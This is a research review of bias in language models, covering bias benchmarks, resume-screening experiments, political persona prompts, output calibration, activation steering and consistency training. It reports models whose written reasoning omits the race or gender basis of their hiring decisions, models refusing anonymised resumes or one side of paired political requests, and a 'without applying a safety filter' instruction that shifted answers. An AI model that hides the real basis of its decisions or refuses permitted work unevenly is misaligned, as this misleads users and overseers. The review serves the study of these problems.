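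To test whether the prompts did more than encourage models to answer "unknown", Yang and colleagues removed that option. On ambiguous questions, Mistral had favoured the stereotyped answer by 15.7 percentage points, and the added phrase reduced this to 1.5. The phrase therefore changed which person the model picked, but wrong answers on unambiguous questions also rose from 12% to 30%, so some of the drop in bias may come from guessing.

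A model can look fairer because it avoids answering, even without a fairness instruction. Paxton and colleagues tested small models after quantization, which saves memory by storing the parameters less precisely. Of 50 quantized versions, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often than the original when the text contained the answer. The results also depended on the task's wording, and the share of biased answers changed in the same direction under all five wordings in only 14 of the 50 versions.

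Newer models may also have seen BBQ in training. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) compares BBQ with three less familiar question sets in the same format. Models answered "unknown" most often on BBQ. In their written reasoning about ambiguous questions, they sometimes repeated text word for word from the unambiguous versions, which were not in the prompt. A good BBQ score may therefore partly reflect memory of the test.

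### Hiring decisions with realistic details

Many employers use language models to screen job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions work for this task. They took real resumes from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. A model then decided whether to interview each candidate, answering "yes" or "no". They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates for the same resumes.

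Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, taken from work by Tamkin and colleagues, warned of legal consequences and prohibited discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement about equal opportunity.

In the bare version of the test, the racial gaps were small. The researchers then kept the same instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, its office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table gives the average racial gap across the four instructions, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more interviews for Black candidates.

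| Model | Bare test | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. One was already present in the bare test, where GPT-4o selected women for interviews 3.9 percentage points more often than men on average, despite the instructions to be fair.

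Part of the increase in the racial gaps could be a ceiling effect. In the bare test, the models accepted most candidates, which left little room for a gap. With Meta's details, they accepted far fewer. The log-odds scale from earlier sections helps separate this effect from a change in the models' preference, because a fixed preference has the same size on that scale at any acceptance rate. On this scale, Mistral's racial gap grew from 0.17 to 0.49 and Claude's from 0.09 to 0.41, so the added details strengthened the preference as well as making it easier to see.

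Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

No instruction worked best for every model. The instruction that forbade discrimination in both directions reduced Mistral's racial gap to 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 points for the other three instructions. With Gemini, the same instruction left a gap of 10.8 points, while the reminder about the law left 6.2.

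Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision reduced the gaps to almost nothing for Gemini and to 3.9 points for GPT-4o. When the prompt also said that only about the top 10% of applicants should get an interview, the gaps grew again, to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 points for GPT-4o.

Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning did not reveal its bias. Karvonen and Marks tested the model, which is trained to reason, in a setting where it selected Black candidates and women for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 resumes, changing only the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same resume, partly because he lacked experience at modern tech companies.

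### Why the bias favours Black and female candidates

Post-training seems to be the main reason these gaps run against the pattern many people expect. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations. Tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The researchers also compared ten base models with their tuned versions and found that post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates.

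The right instruction depends on the direction of the bias. A developer who assumes that a model discriminates against women might tell it to avoid disadvantaging them. If the model already favours women, that instruction could increase the bias. It would also do nothing for disabled applicants. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias before choosing the wording.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the setting. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on resumes for jobs in Singapore and found that Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, while Malay and Indian candidates did worst.

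### Editing the model's internal signals

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the bias inside the four open models, with a method called affine concept editing. They ran each model on a separate set of machine-written decision scenarios and recorded its internal states. The difference between the average states for two groups, such as Black and White candidates, gives a direction associated with race. They then edited every state as the model read a resume:

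v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the original state, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the state's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 1 and 3 along this direction, the edit moves every candidate to 2 and leaves the rest of the state alone. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer. The parameters stay the same, but the method requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't available to someone who only uses GPT-4o or Claude through a company's service.

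The correction nearly eliminated the average racial gap in all four models (see the last column of the table above). It also worked when the resume's only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This is encouraging because the scenarios used to find the direction contained no such clues.

Karvonen and Marks's claim that bias always stayed below 2.5% after the correction holds only for averages over the four instructions, in which opposite gaps can cancel out. With single instructions, Gemma 3 12B still had a racial gap of 4.5 points in the college test and a gender gap of 5.4 points in the test with Meta's details.

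The edit had side effects too. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B also became more lenient, going from accepting 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates to accepting about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to removing bias, but closing the gap wouldn't by itself raise both rates above 59%.

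### Tests from 2026

Karvonen and Marks report no results from their hiring study without an anti-bias instruction, so their figures show how much bias remained but not how much the instructions removed. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without such an instruction. The models scored 60 Japanese-style resumes from 1 to 10, with each resume appearing under 12 male and 12 female names.

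Without an instruction, female names scored 0.162 points higher on average. When the researchers told the models to disregard name and gender completely, the advantage was still 0.137. They estimate that the instruction changed the bias by −0.023 points (95% interval −0.068 to +0.021), so it may have done nothing, and at best it removed about two-fifths of the bias. They tested only one wording, so a different one might do better.

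Removing the names necessarily eliminated the gap, because it made the male and female versions of each prompt identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder. Real resumes also contain other clues. Those in the Singapore study had no names, but models could still infer ethnicity and gender very accurately from languages, hobbies and volunteer work.

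Asking models to explain their decisions has not reliably reduced bias either. In the Singapore study, Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale slightly increased the average gap between groups, though some models improved. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither asking for reasons nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the data and the rest of the prompt.

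Some recent models may have less bias to correct. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the name, and did not instruct the models to avoid bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black candidates by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no significant racial gap. One of those four, GPT-5.4 mini, had no significant gender gap either.

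That result is good news about GPT-5.4 mini's default behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model would respond in a realistic hiring system. Gao and colleagues gave the model the firm, job title and location but no description of the company's culture, and they switched off its reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet also looked nearly unbiased in a test with little context, though that prompt included an anti-bias instruction. Its racial gap grew to almost nine points when the prompt described Meta.

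## How far can a prompt move a model's political answers?

A prompt that tells a model which political views to hold can move its questionnaire answers from one end of the scale to the other, whereas anti-bias instructions left sizeable gaps in some hiring tests. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) showed this for seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model responded to 70 political statements by choosing one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It did this ten times with no persona and ten times with each of 12 personas, which gave 63,700 answers across the seven models.

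A persona here is a system prompt of 70 to 250 words that assigns the model a set of beliefs. The 12 personas cover four directions (economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian), each in moderate, stronger and extreme versions. The extreme authoritarian persona made all seven models' answers favor state authority. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), their average score fell from about 56 to about 6. The extreme libertarian persona raised the average by 29 points.

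Prompt length alone does not explain such shifts, at least in DeepSeek V3.1, the only model on which the researchers tested this. A 228-word persona with no political content moved its answers by 4 points, while the four extreme personas moved them by an average of 38.

### What "88% of the variance" means

Bućan and colleagues report that the persona explains 88% of the variance in the economic scores and 93% of the variance in the scores for progress against tradition. The identity of the model explains only 2.5% and 0.7%. To get such figures, researchers measure how far each score lies from the overall average, square these distances and add them up. They then do the same with each score replaced by the average for its persona, and divide:

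share explained by persona = Σ(persona average − overall average)² / Σ(score − overall average)².

The model's share is calculated with the same formula, using each model's average instead of each persona's. Both shares depend on which prompts the researchers choose. In the following invented example, models A and B each answer under two prompts, and B scores 10 points higher than A under both.

| What the two prompts vary | Scores of model A | Scores of model B | Share explained by prompt | Share explained by model |
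|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme personas | 80 and 20 | 90 and 30 | 97% | 3% |
| Mild personas | 55 and 45 | 65 and 55 | 50% | 50% |
| Wording only | 51 and 49 | 61 and 59 | 4% | 96% |

In the first row, the overall average is 55 and the two personas average 85 and 25, each 30 points away. With four scores, the persona accounts for 4 × 30² = 3,600. The two models average 50 and 60, each 5 points away, so the model accounts for 4 × 5² = 100. The persona therefore explains 97% of the total of 3,700. In the last row, the models are just as far apart, but the choice of model explains 96% of the total because the change in wording moves each score by only two points.

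The 2026 audit by Sakhawat and colleagues found that the identity of the model explained over 90% of the variance, which seems to contradict the result from Bućan and colleagues. The same arithmetic shows how both results can be true of the same models. According to Bućan and colleagues, the 2026 audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. It therefore resembles the last row, while the audit by Bućan and colleagues resembles the first.

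Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's large share is partly built into their design, since they wrote the personas to span the political range. They argue that the models' small share is not built in, because a model that gave the same answers under every persona would have raised it. This is only partly right, because more extreme personas shrink the models' share even if the models differ as much as before. Also, if one model stayed at 50 while the others swung evenly between 20 and 80, it would have the same average as they do and add nothing to the models' share. It would instead raise a separate term for how differently the models react to the same persona, which was 8% for economics and 5% for progress against tradition.

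The distances in points are better evidence than the percentages. Across the 12 personas, the models moved far from their default positions, by an average of 24 points (DeepSeek) to 33 points (Kimi K2) on scales of 0 to 100.

Right-wing prompts can look more powerful than left-wing ones because the models mostly start on the left. All seven began on the progressive side, and all but Grok began on the economic left. The extreme right-wing economic persona moved them by 52 points on average and the extreme left-wing one by 38, because they started further from the right-wing extreme. They did not follow the right-wing persona more faithfully, since they ended up 11 points from the right-wing extreme and 8 points from the left-wing one. The models' starting positions may also explain part of the imbalance that Törnberg and Schimmel found when users declared a party.

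### Prompts that seemed to do little

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, came to a conclusion that sounds like the opposite: prompts could not steer instruction-tuned models to the other side of the political spectrum. They tested 11 models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. Each statement appeared in its original form, as a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning. They combined each version with ten prefixes and scored the answers as

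bias = (R − L) / 2,

where R is the share of right-wing statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with, and L is the same for left-wing statements. A model with L = 0.5 and R = −0.3 scores −0.4, which is a left lean on a scale from −1 to +1.

The tuned models generally kept their left lean whatever the prefix, although two of the requests for an opinion moved GPT-4 almost to the centre. The base version of Llama 2 7B was much less stable and could score left or right of centre depending on the prefix.

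However, the prefixes were phrases such as "Please respond to the provided statement", and one was blank. None described a conservative or asked for a conservative answer. The experiment shows that these older models kept their lean when the request was reworded, but it did not test whether a persona could reverse that lean.

Some wording with no political content still shifts a model's political answers. Debevc and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this instruction moved their scores 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to +10. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by more than one step on the four-step answer scale. The instruction apparently made models agree with whatever a statement claimed, and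 agreeing with many of the questionnaire's statements raises the authoritarian score.

In two experiments, *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) found that most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers when prompted to take a left-wing or right-wing stance. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and, surprisingly, Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models in the study. Both experiments used 200 yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared each model's answers under the left-wing and right-wing prompts. In the first, the system prompt only told the model to answer from a left or right ideology. In the second, it also listed positions on nine topics, such as gun control and healthcare.

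In the third experiment, the researchers instead put four example political questions with answers in the user's message. A left-wing set might include a question about universal healthcare with the answer "yes". Each topic also had a question whose left-wing answer was "no", and the researchers mixed the two kinds so that a model could not just copy one word. This time most models shifted, mainly on economic questions, and they shifted more as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

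A further check undermines the impression that demonstrations work where system prompts fail. The researchers reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. A model that had picked up a left-wing outlook from the demonstrations should have kept it, but most models shifted in the opposite direction. The demonstrations may have changed how readily these models said "yes" rather than which side they took. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires.

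Only the GPT-5 models and Gemma 2 2B behaved consistently in this check, and they had already responded to the system prompts. In a final experiment with both kinds of question and nine demonstrations, the GPT-5 models' answers shifted on both kinds of freedom in all six languages tested. Llama 3.3 70B's answers barely changed in English.

Even for the GPT-5 models, the average probability of "yes" changed much less than the headline measure suggests. That measure counts the questions on which the most probable answer changed, and a rise in the probability of "yes" from 45% to 55% is enough to change that answer.

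### Length, age and answer format

Adding a short label to a prompt can shift a model's political answers a long way. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Most results stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, although business personas moved to the right on economics and history personas to the left. Adding the label "right-authoritarian" to every description moved all seven models in the intended direction. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 points to the right and 7.2 points towards the authoritarian end.

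Debevc and colleagues found that long descriptions pushed larger models further towards the economic extremes than short labels did, but made no difference in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. More forceful language can backfire. In the audit by Bućan and colleagues, five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the extreme left persona than under the one a step milder.

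Model size has a clearer effect. In the experiment by Bernardelle and colleagues, the label "left-libertarian" moved Qwen 2.5 7B 2.8 points to the right on economics, and two other small models also moved right. All three models with at least 70 billion parameters moved left. Debevc and colleagues found a similar contrast within the Gemma 3 family. The 12B model scored −7.4 on economics as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire, while the 1B model stayed near the centre in every role.

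Model size and age can't explain all the differences, because two of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and got very different results. Its answers moved 4.5 points to the right and 3.7 towards authority when Bernardelle and colleagues added the label "right-authoritarian", but hardly changed under Bianchi and colleagues' system prompts. The first label Bianchi and colleagues used was just "right", which is vaguer. Their prompts also contained four non-political demonstrations with random answers, which may have weakened the label's effect, and they ran a compressed version of the model. None of the studies changed these details one at a time, so the cause remains unclear.

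Bućan and colleagues made every model pick one of five labels, which probably makes personas appear to shift answers more than they do in ordinary use. With no persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose "neutral" 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6%. The average across all seven models was 38%, and it fell to 2% under the extreme left persona. Much of the movement therefore came from answers changing from "neutral" to one side. The researchers acknowledge that the format may exaggerate the effect of personas, and they have not repeated the audit with free-text answers.

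### Moving a model and making it neutral

None of the 12 personas in that audit is centrist, so the audit doesn't show whether a prompt can keep a model's answers centrist. Debevc and colleagues did test a centrist persona. They counted how often a model answered "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" and how often its answer leaned left or libertarian, where 50% would mean no lean.

| Model and persona | Strong answers (economic) | Strong answers (social) | Left answers (economic) | Libertarian answers (social) |
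|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, none | 61% | 57% | 71% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, centrist | 21% | 26% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 32B, none | 67% | 66% | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 32B, centrist | 41% | 47% | 64% | 67% |

The centrist persona made the answers milder, but most stayed on the same political side. Where the model had strongly agreed with a left-wing statement, it now tended to simply agree. Milder answers bring the overall score closer to zero, so an auditor who looked only at the score could mistake them for balanced ones.

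Someone might instead tone down a right-wing persona until it cancels the model's lean, but such a prompt would probably need tuning for each model. Bućan and colleagues measured how far each persona shifted each of the 70 answers, then compared these shifts between models. The average correlation between two models was 0.66 to 0.81 for the extreme personas, depending on the direction, but only 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate ones. Some of this difference may be noise, since small shifts are harder to measure. If the difference is real, models react less alike to the mild prompts that a correction would require than to extreme ones.

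A persona can also change a model's answers on topics the persona doesn't mention. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote personas that combined an economic position with a position on government power and did not mention social traditions. The right-wing, authoritarian persona made all seven models give more socially traditional answers as well. A developer who used a persona like this to balance a model's answers on taxes could also change its answers on marriage.

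Some combinations of views are hard to produce by prompting. Debevc and colleagues asked models to answer as an authoritarian left-winger. Excluding the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, as requested, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian, about the rate expected by chance. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected the statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. That is a reasonable way to play the part, so the low figure may be due as much to what the questionnaire counts as authoritarian as to the models.

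Bućan and colleagues argue that when prompting cannot move a model to some political position, the developer has to change the model. Their evidence for such limits is thin, because they tried only four combined personas on each pair of scales, and other prompts might produce positions that these did not. With the personas that combined economics and government power, GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen reached all four combinations, including the authoritarian left.

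Specifying the form of the answer may produce more neutral answers than giving the model a centrist identity. When Stray and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to present both sides, conservative and liberal readers approved of its answers almost equally.

### Effects outside the questionnaire

If a persona really changed a model's political outlook, it should also affect tasks that involve political judgement. Debevc and colleagues had the same Gemma and Qwen models decide whether 13,320 texts were hate speech against one of ten groups, including Muslims, Christians, women and men. The personas that had moved questionnaire scores by several points had a modest effect here, shifting the average probability of a "hate speech" verdict by at most about 13 percentage points (measured as a standard deviation). Rewording the instruction had effects of a similar size.

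This average covers all ten groups, so a persona that made a model stricter about insults against Christians and more lenient about insults against Muslims might leave the average unchanged. The result is good evidence that personas don't make models much stricter or more lenient overall, but weaker evidence that they don't affect how models treat particular groups.

In a second task, the models judged whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude towards their subject. Left, right, libertarian and authoritarian personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points on average, and the centrist persona lowered it by about 3. Thirty topics is a small sample, but the result suggests that a political role can make a model worse at a task that requires only careful reading. A developer who adds a persona to correct a lean should check whether it also lowers accuracy on such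 tasks.

Researchers also use personas to simulate the opinions of a whole population. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) compared such simulations with real choices by 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. Each person had made 20 choices, each between two policy proposals. The models received the person's age, sex and position on a numbered left–right scale, then chose between the same proposals.

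In one experiment with Qwen3 32B, researchers added a line to the prompt stating which end of the scale meant extreme left and which extreme right. This changed 20% to 28% of the choices, depending on the country. They then measured how differently left-wing and right-wing people valued each proposal, and correlated the simulated differences with the real ones.

| Country | Correlation, numbers only | Correlation, ends of scale labelled | Diversity, numbers only | Diversity, ends of scale labelled |
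|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.44 | 0.41 | 6% | 2% |
| France | 0.49 | 0.83 | 10% | 28% |
| Brazil | 0.41 | 0.77 | 3% | 19% |

(Diversity is the spread of simulated opinions as a percentage of the spread among real people. All figures are for the original order of the proposals.)

When the prompt gave only numbers, the model got Chile's political divide roughly backwards. Adding one line corrected the direction, but the simulated people remained far more alike than the real ones. The clearer prompt made them even more alike in Chile. It made them more diverse in France and Brazil, but those gains did not persist when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. The model's answers matched the real individuals' choices only 3 to 4 percentage points more often.

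Part of the missing diversity comes from the short descriptions. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge that age, sex and a single number for political position cannot distinguish two 40-year-old women who both place themselves in the centre. Richer descriptions might do better. But a simulation that roughly matches the difference between left and right can still badly understate how much people disagree within each camp.

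### The language of the prompt

Changing the language of a prompt can shift a model's political slant. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination of model, topic and language, they collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten with no requested stance. They trained a classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to place the passages with no requested stance on a scale between the two. They call the average position of these passages the neutral point.

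In the study, language explained 62% of the systematic variance in the neutral point, the topic 26%, and the choice of model 12%. But systematic variance was only 12% of the total variance, so language explained about 7% of the total and the model between 1% and 2%. The other 88% of the total was variation among passages that the same model wrote on the same topic in the same language.

Amayuelas and colleagues attribute this variation to the prompts, because it was just as large when they turned off random sampling. But the prompts differed in more than wording. One might ask for a news article about the economic side of immigration and another for an editorial about another aspect, so we would expect the passages to differ.

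No language leaned the same way on every topic, which rules out a simple correction such as "shift all Thai answers slightly". Changing models would not help much either, because the models shared much of the pattern. On average, each model's results correlated at 0.61 with the mean of the other ten. However, all the models received the same translated phrases, so a slightly slanted translation would have affected them all. The researchers estimated that swapping one phrase for a near-synonym, such as "regarding" for "about", moved the neutral point by 0.16, more than half as much as changing the language (0.28) and more than changing the model (0.09).

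The requests without a stance used words like "about" and "regarding" and contained no instruction to be balanced, so the experiment measured what models write by default in each language. Explicitly telling models to cover both sides might make their output more similar across languages, but the researchers did not test this.

### Personas in longer conversations

These experiments used short exchanges, in which the persona and the question were close together. A persona may wear off over a long conversation. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues had language models debate political issues from assigned perspectives, and the simulated debaters tended to drift towards the model's own leaning. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to change that leaning, the debaters drifted towards the new one. We would expect this if the persona had offset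 the stored preference without removing it, although the models are now old.

Bućan and colleagues measured a model's political position under a fixed system prompt, but did not test whether that position drifts over a conversation. They call it an open question whether conversation alone could move a model as far as a system prompt does. They also cite a benchmark by Jiang and colleagues in which even leading models did not reliably keep track of a user's preferences during a conversation. To find out whether a persona lasts, an auditor would have to repeat the political questions after twenty or thirty turns.

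## What reduces stored bias when prompting does not?

A persona can wear off during a long conversation, and the anti-bias instructions in the hiring tests left large gaps between groups. A user can instead correct the model's output probabilities, shift its internal signals while it runs, or train it further to change its parameters. Each method requires more access to the model than the one before.

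### Correcting the output

Zhao and colleagues turned their "N/A" test into a correction method called contextual calibration. The user puts a blank input in place of the text to be judged and records the probability the model gives each label. For every real input, the user divides each label's probability by its probability for the blank input and picks the label with the highest result.

Suppose a model gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30% on a blank input, and 60% and 40% on a real question. The uncorrected answer is "yes". Dividing gives

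yes: 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.857
no: 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.333.

Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 39% for "yes" and 61% for "no", so the corrected answer is "no". The real question made "yes" less likely than it was with no question, and calibration treats that drop as evidence for "no". On the log-odds scale, the method subtracts the 0.85 for the blank input from the 0.41 for the real question, which leaves −0.44.

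Calibration works well when a bias shifts all the answers by a similar amount. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" too high a probability for nearly every review, but still ranked the good reviews above the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found that raising the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 68% would have made GPT-3 94% accurate. Calibration estimates such a cut-off without labelled data. With no demonstrations in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles into four topics from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made little difference where the prompt already worked. With eight demonstrations, accuracy on film reviews went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

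"N/A" can be a bad choice of blank. In one task, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that when both slots contain "N/A", the model tends to treat them as a match because the two strings are the same. Dividing by that result adds a bias against matches.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found another problem, which a blank input like "N/A" can't detect. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, label tweets as hateful or neutral. Random English words produced no preference for either label, but random words drawn from the tweets produced "hate" with a probability of 95%. The dataset's vocabulary was enough to bias the model toward "hate", whatever the tweets said.

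This version of calibration therefore makes its blank inputs from the texts to be classified. It draws random words from those texts until it has a string of average length, then records the probability the model gives each label. It repeats this 20 times and averages the probabilities for each label. It then divides the model's label probabilities for each real text by these averages. The table shows GPT-3's scores on three tweet datasets, out of 100 and with every label weighted equally.

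| Demonstrations in the prompt | No correction | Zhao and colleagues' method | Fei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Adding demonstrations did not help the uncorrected model, but the new correction added 10 to 15 points. Fei and colleagues chose these datasets because the vocabulary problem was severe in them, so the gains are larger than usual. Across all 24 datasets, the correction improved GPT-J's average score by 20%. It also increased the benefit of adding a task instruction to GPT-3's eight demonstrations, from 0.3 points to 6.8.

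Both methods assume that a blank input should split the model's predictions evenly between the labels. If nine in ten tweets in a collection are hateful, their vocabulary is a clue to the correct label, and dividing out its effect will make the model miss some hateful tweets.

A more basic limitation for political questions is that calibration corrects a preference for an answer word, not any lean on the subject. If the assistant that answers "yes" to the insurance subsidy question 80% of the time also answers "yes" to a blank question 70% of the time, calibration lowers the 80% to 63%. Any lean on subsidies remains, because the blank question contained nothing about them. On a question where the left-wing answer is "no", the same correction would push the model further to the left.

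Free text is even harder to correct, because it has no short, fixed list of labels like a classification task does. At every step the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and the slant in an essay on rent control can come from which argument it puts first or which facts it leaves out. No blank input shows what an unslanted essay would look like. For tasks with written answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, and they left open-ended writing to future work. The user also needs the label probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* mentions that they were unavailable for GPT-5.

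### Shifting internal signals

Activation steering can affect free text because it changes the activations, the internal signals from which the model computes every word. It requires a direction in those activations that corresponds to the bias. According to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), Kim, Evans and Schein found in 2025 that political perspective corresponds to roughly linear directions. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this work and reports that changing the outputs of selected attention heads moved models towards a chosen ideology in several languages, and that the shift was consistent across paraphrased prompts.

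Those experiments show that steering can move a model towards an ideology. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tried to steer models towards neutrality. They did this because they had found that five-message conversations with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo widened Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump among 695 registered voters from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, even though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

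To find the direction, the researchers wrote 530 prompts for Llama 3.1. Most were requests to judge a statement from a political quiz, either as "a politically independent person" or as "a typical Democrat". The rest were requests for a two-sentence speech by an independent or a Democratic candidate. The researchers included the speeches to avoid finding a direction that merely separates agreement from disagreement. They recorded the model's activations for both roles and used a standard statistical method to extract the main direction of difference. They then pushed the activations towards the independent side while the model answered ordinary questions.

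Steering changed the 8-billion-parameter model's response to the claim that governments should raise taxes on the rich from agreement to "neither". Before steering, the model refused to answer when asked about the benefits of Trump's immigration enforcement but listed benefits of Biden's. After steering, it discussed benefits and drawbacks for both. The 70-billion-parameter model stopped naming Biden as its choice for president after steering.

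These are selected examples, and Potter and colleagues give no figure for how much the lean fell overall. They also chose the layers and the strength of the push by reading sample answers, so the examples may look better than these settings' typical results. Some of the change looks like a move towards declining to answer, as one would expect from a direction defined by an independent's replies. If a user asks only for the benefits of a policy and gets its drawbacks as well, the answer is more balanced than they wanted.

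The best measurements come from the hiring study described earlier, where editing the models' internal signals removed nearly all of the average racial gap in four models but noticeably lowered one model's exam scores.

No single steering strength can neutralise a lean that varies by topic. Under the log-odds formula, a given push shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount, so a push that takes one answer from 80% "yes" to 50% overshoots on another, taking it from 50% to 20%. The edit in the hiring study avoids this problem because it moves every candidate to the same point instead of by the same distance. A very strong push can also damage the content of the answers. In the experiments with Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, pushing along the whole partisan direction made the model invent political authorities.

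### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Further training changes the parameters, so its effect doesn't depend on adding a prompt or other intervention each time the model is used. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to handle opposing political subjects in the same way. They wanted to reduce what they call covert bias, which shows in how a model writes rather than in the opinions it states. For example, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of particular practices and governments.

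Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce, or Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. Separate prompts ask the model to write about how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. Each prompt is phrased five ways, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 grades the answers on two measures. *Sentiment consistency* is high when the two answers in a pair use similar framing and tone. To grade this, GPT-5.5 looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only. *Helpfulness consistency* is high when the answers do what the user asked.

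Phan and colleagues need both measures because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A model that hedges about everything is perfectly symmetrical in tone but unhelpful, while one that writes propaganda for whichever side the user names is always helpful but often slanted.

Despite its name, the second measure averages the helpfulness of individual answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helps the left and refuses the right would score 50%, the same as one that half-helps both.

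The training data came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which the researchers filtered down to about 500 political topics. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, then answered "Tell me about" the topic, and Gemini placed its answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing version) to 5 (like the right-wing version). The reward was

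reward = balance points × helpfulness points,

with 4 balance points for a score of 3, 2 points for a score of 2 or 4, and 1 point for a score of 1 or 5.

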